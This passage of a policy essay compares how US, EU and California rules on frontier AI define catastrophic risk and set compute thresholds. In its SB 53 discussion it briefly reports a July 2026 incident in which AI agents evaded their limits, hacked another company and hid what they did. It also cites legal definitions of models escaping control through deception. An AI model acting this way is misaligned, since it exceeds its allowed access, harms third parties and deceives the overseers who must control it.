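In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies tell the government when they were training very large models and share their safety test results. The order covered models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, including by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Biden's officials required these reports without saying how likely such evasion was.

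Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. It did not argue that catastrophe was impossible, and the case for repeal did not depend on that claim. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the goal. The change was easy because Biden had acted without Congress. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

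The administration dropped the word "safety" but kept much of the old policy's work on misuse, as Britain had. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mostly about building faster, but it also directed the government's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

### Did denial prevent action?

The strongest American interventions came in June 2026, three months before Trump called the danger a hoax. His order on voluntary early access to new models stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. In the Lords debate four days after the withdrawal, a peer said Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the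 government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a "de facto" licensing system.

In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Companies therefore have to guess at its terms.

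So dismissing the risk did not stop the government from acting. It cannot have caused the informal approach either, because that came first, and the administration disliked regulation long before Trump said anything about extinction. An administration that opposes formal rules but wants to stop a particular model will use whatever power is most readily available, and in June that was export control. The denial may have helped to keep policy informal afterwards. To publish a test for dangerous models, officials would have to describe the danger, and to ask Congress for a licensing law, the president would have to explain what the licences were for. After 14 September, that explanation would have contradicted his own statement.

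The secrecy also has an innocent explanation. A government that publishes exactly how it tests for biological weapons knowledge gives some help to anyone trying to cheat, and the British institute also withholds sensitive details. That would justify withholding the questions, but it is harder to see why it would justify withholding the procedure, such as who decides, how long a company has to respond and how it can appeal.

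Informal action has drawbacks that a published rule avoids. Anthropic's customers abroad lost two models with almost no warning. Members of Congress can't check whether the government treats friendly and unfriendly companies alike, which matters when the Pentagon is in a legal dispute with one of them. A policy that officials have barely written down can also end without being repealed, whereas Biden's order was public, so people knew what Trump was ending.

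Supporters of the present approach could say that it is fast. The Commerce Department acted within hours, while the British government has gone more than two years without introducing a bill. In an emergency, a determined official with broad power may be more useful than a good statute that is still in draft. I find this argument less persuasive because people outside the government cannot tell what the emergency in June was.

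Denying the danger probably mattered more abroad than at home. On 9 November Trump said he was open to guardrails, and days later he rejected global rules. A president who calls the danger exaggerated can still impose domestic controls quietly, but signing a treaty on it would be public. Burnham seemed to have this in mind on 30 November, when he appealed to the Americans by speaking of the missing guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase".

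Barker (2026) asks, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* A G20 chair can set an agenda and call meetings, but the group works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. As of 5 December, the United States was due to host this year's summit in Miami in mid-December and then hand the chair to Britain, and the institute had not yet published its standards. If the American delegation allows the four principles into the final text, Trump's denial will have been less of an obstacle than it appears. If it does not, Britain can try again in 2027, but will have lost a year.

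### Europe: a definition instead of a forecast

The European Union passed the most demanding law on frontier AI in 2024 without any government having to say how likely a catastrophe was. It did this by defining "systemic risk" in the AI Act as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to things such as public health, safety, security or fundamental rights.

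That wording is broad enough to cover almost anyone's fears about AI. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, mentions chemical and biological weapons, "issues of control" and models that copy themselves, as well as disinformation and discrimination. The breadth was useful because the governments disagreed. In November 2023, less than three weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration with its warning of catastrophic harm, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct. All three voted for the EU's finished AI Act a few months later. A clause about the probability of losing control of AI would have forced the governments to confront their disagreement, and the law might not have passed.

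The European Parliament had been pushing for rules on these models since the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, and three signatories of the Bletchley declaration resisted them. The declaration's language therefore did not produce the AI Act. But the Act does show that vague words can sometimes make firm action possible, which is an example of Eisenberg's unified diversity. This vagueness differs from that of a minister's speech because specific duties follow from it.

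The threshold for those duties is an amount of computing, not a probability. Lawmakers presumed that a model has the necessary capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must then tell the European Commission, test the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model is an exception. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless, but a company can calculate it in advance and a regulator can check it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

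### California: a veto and a second attempt

California reached a similar result after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said he shared its author's concern, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur," but he thought the bill singled out the largest models and ignored how people used them. He then asked a group of researchers for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, and exactly a year after the veto Newsom signed SB 53, which focuses on both.

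Newsom's veto message is more likely than most official statements to have shaped a later decision. He had publicly accepted the danger while rejecting the remedy, which made it awkward for him to reject every remedy, and he had assigned someone to propose another. The ozone negotiators did much the same in 1985. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, would probably have tried again whatever Newsom wrote. The second bill was also easier to sign, since it imposed no general duty to prevent disasters and Anthropic endorsed it.

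SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more exactly than the other law does. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading the control of its developer or user. An incident also counts if the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

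| Text | Computing power that brings a model in | How lawmakers or officials described the harm |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (repealed 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data | "Serious risk" to security, the economy or public health |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10^25 operations | "Systemic" harm that can spread at scale |
| California SB 53, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |

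California's definition of a catastrophe covers events far smaller than the one Coxon warned about. Fifty-one serious injuries would be enough, and many factory accidents and bus crashes have been worse. The low threshold helped politically, because a legislator who dismisses the risk of extinction can easily believe that a cyberattack might cause $1 billion of damage. It also makes "foreseeable" easier to judge, since courts have centuries of practice in deciding whether a defendant should have foreseen an accident but no experience with human extinction.

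The July 2026 incident was not a catastrophe under SB 53's definition. OpenAI's agents evaded their limits and hacked another company, which fits two of the listed forms, but nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53 also requires companies to report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The agents had hidden what they were doing, so there was at least a case for reporting the incident. An official could work through these questions without having a view on extinction.

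SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, while no such rule applies to politicians. The law makes an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### Who sets the threshold

Under both laws, someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, which officials have avoided doing. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but sets no limit on how much risk may remain. The Commission's 2025 code of practice, written to help companies comply, lists loss of control among four risks they must always consider. It asks each company to define its own tiers of risk and explain which it finds acceptable. California similarly requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies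 are now setting the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul committed to work on in 2024 and then stopped mentioning.

Letting a company choose its own threshold may be a way for a government to avoid blame, since it can fault the company if the threshold turns out to be wrong. The arrangement can also be defended as a sensible division of labour, because developers know their models best and the thresholds are public, so outsiders can compare them and complain about the laxest. Which view is more convincing depends largely on whether a regulator ever tells a company that its threshold is too high.

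The Commission's AI Office gained the power to fine companies in August 2026. To fine a company over loss of control, its staff would have to review the company's assessment and decide that the remaining risk was too great. They would need a view on how likely the harm is and what likelihood is acceptable, which the lawmakers left open.
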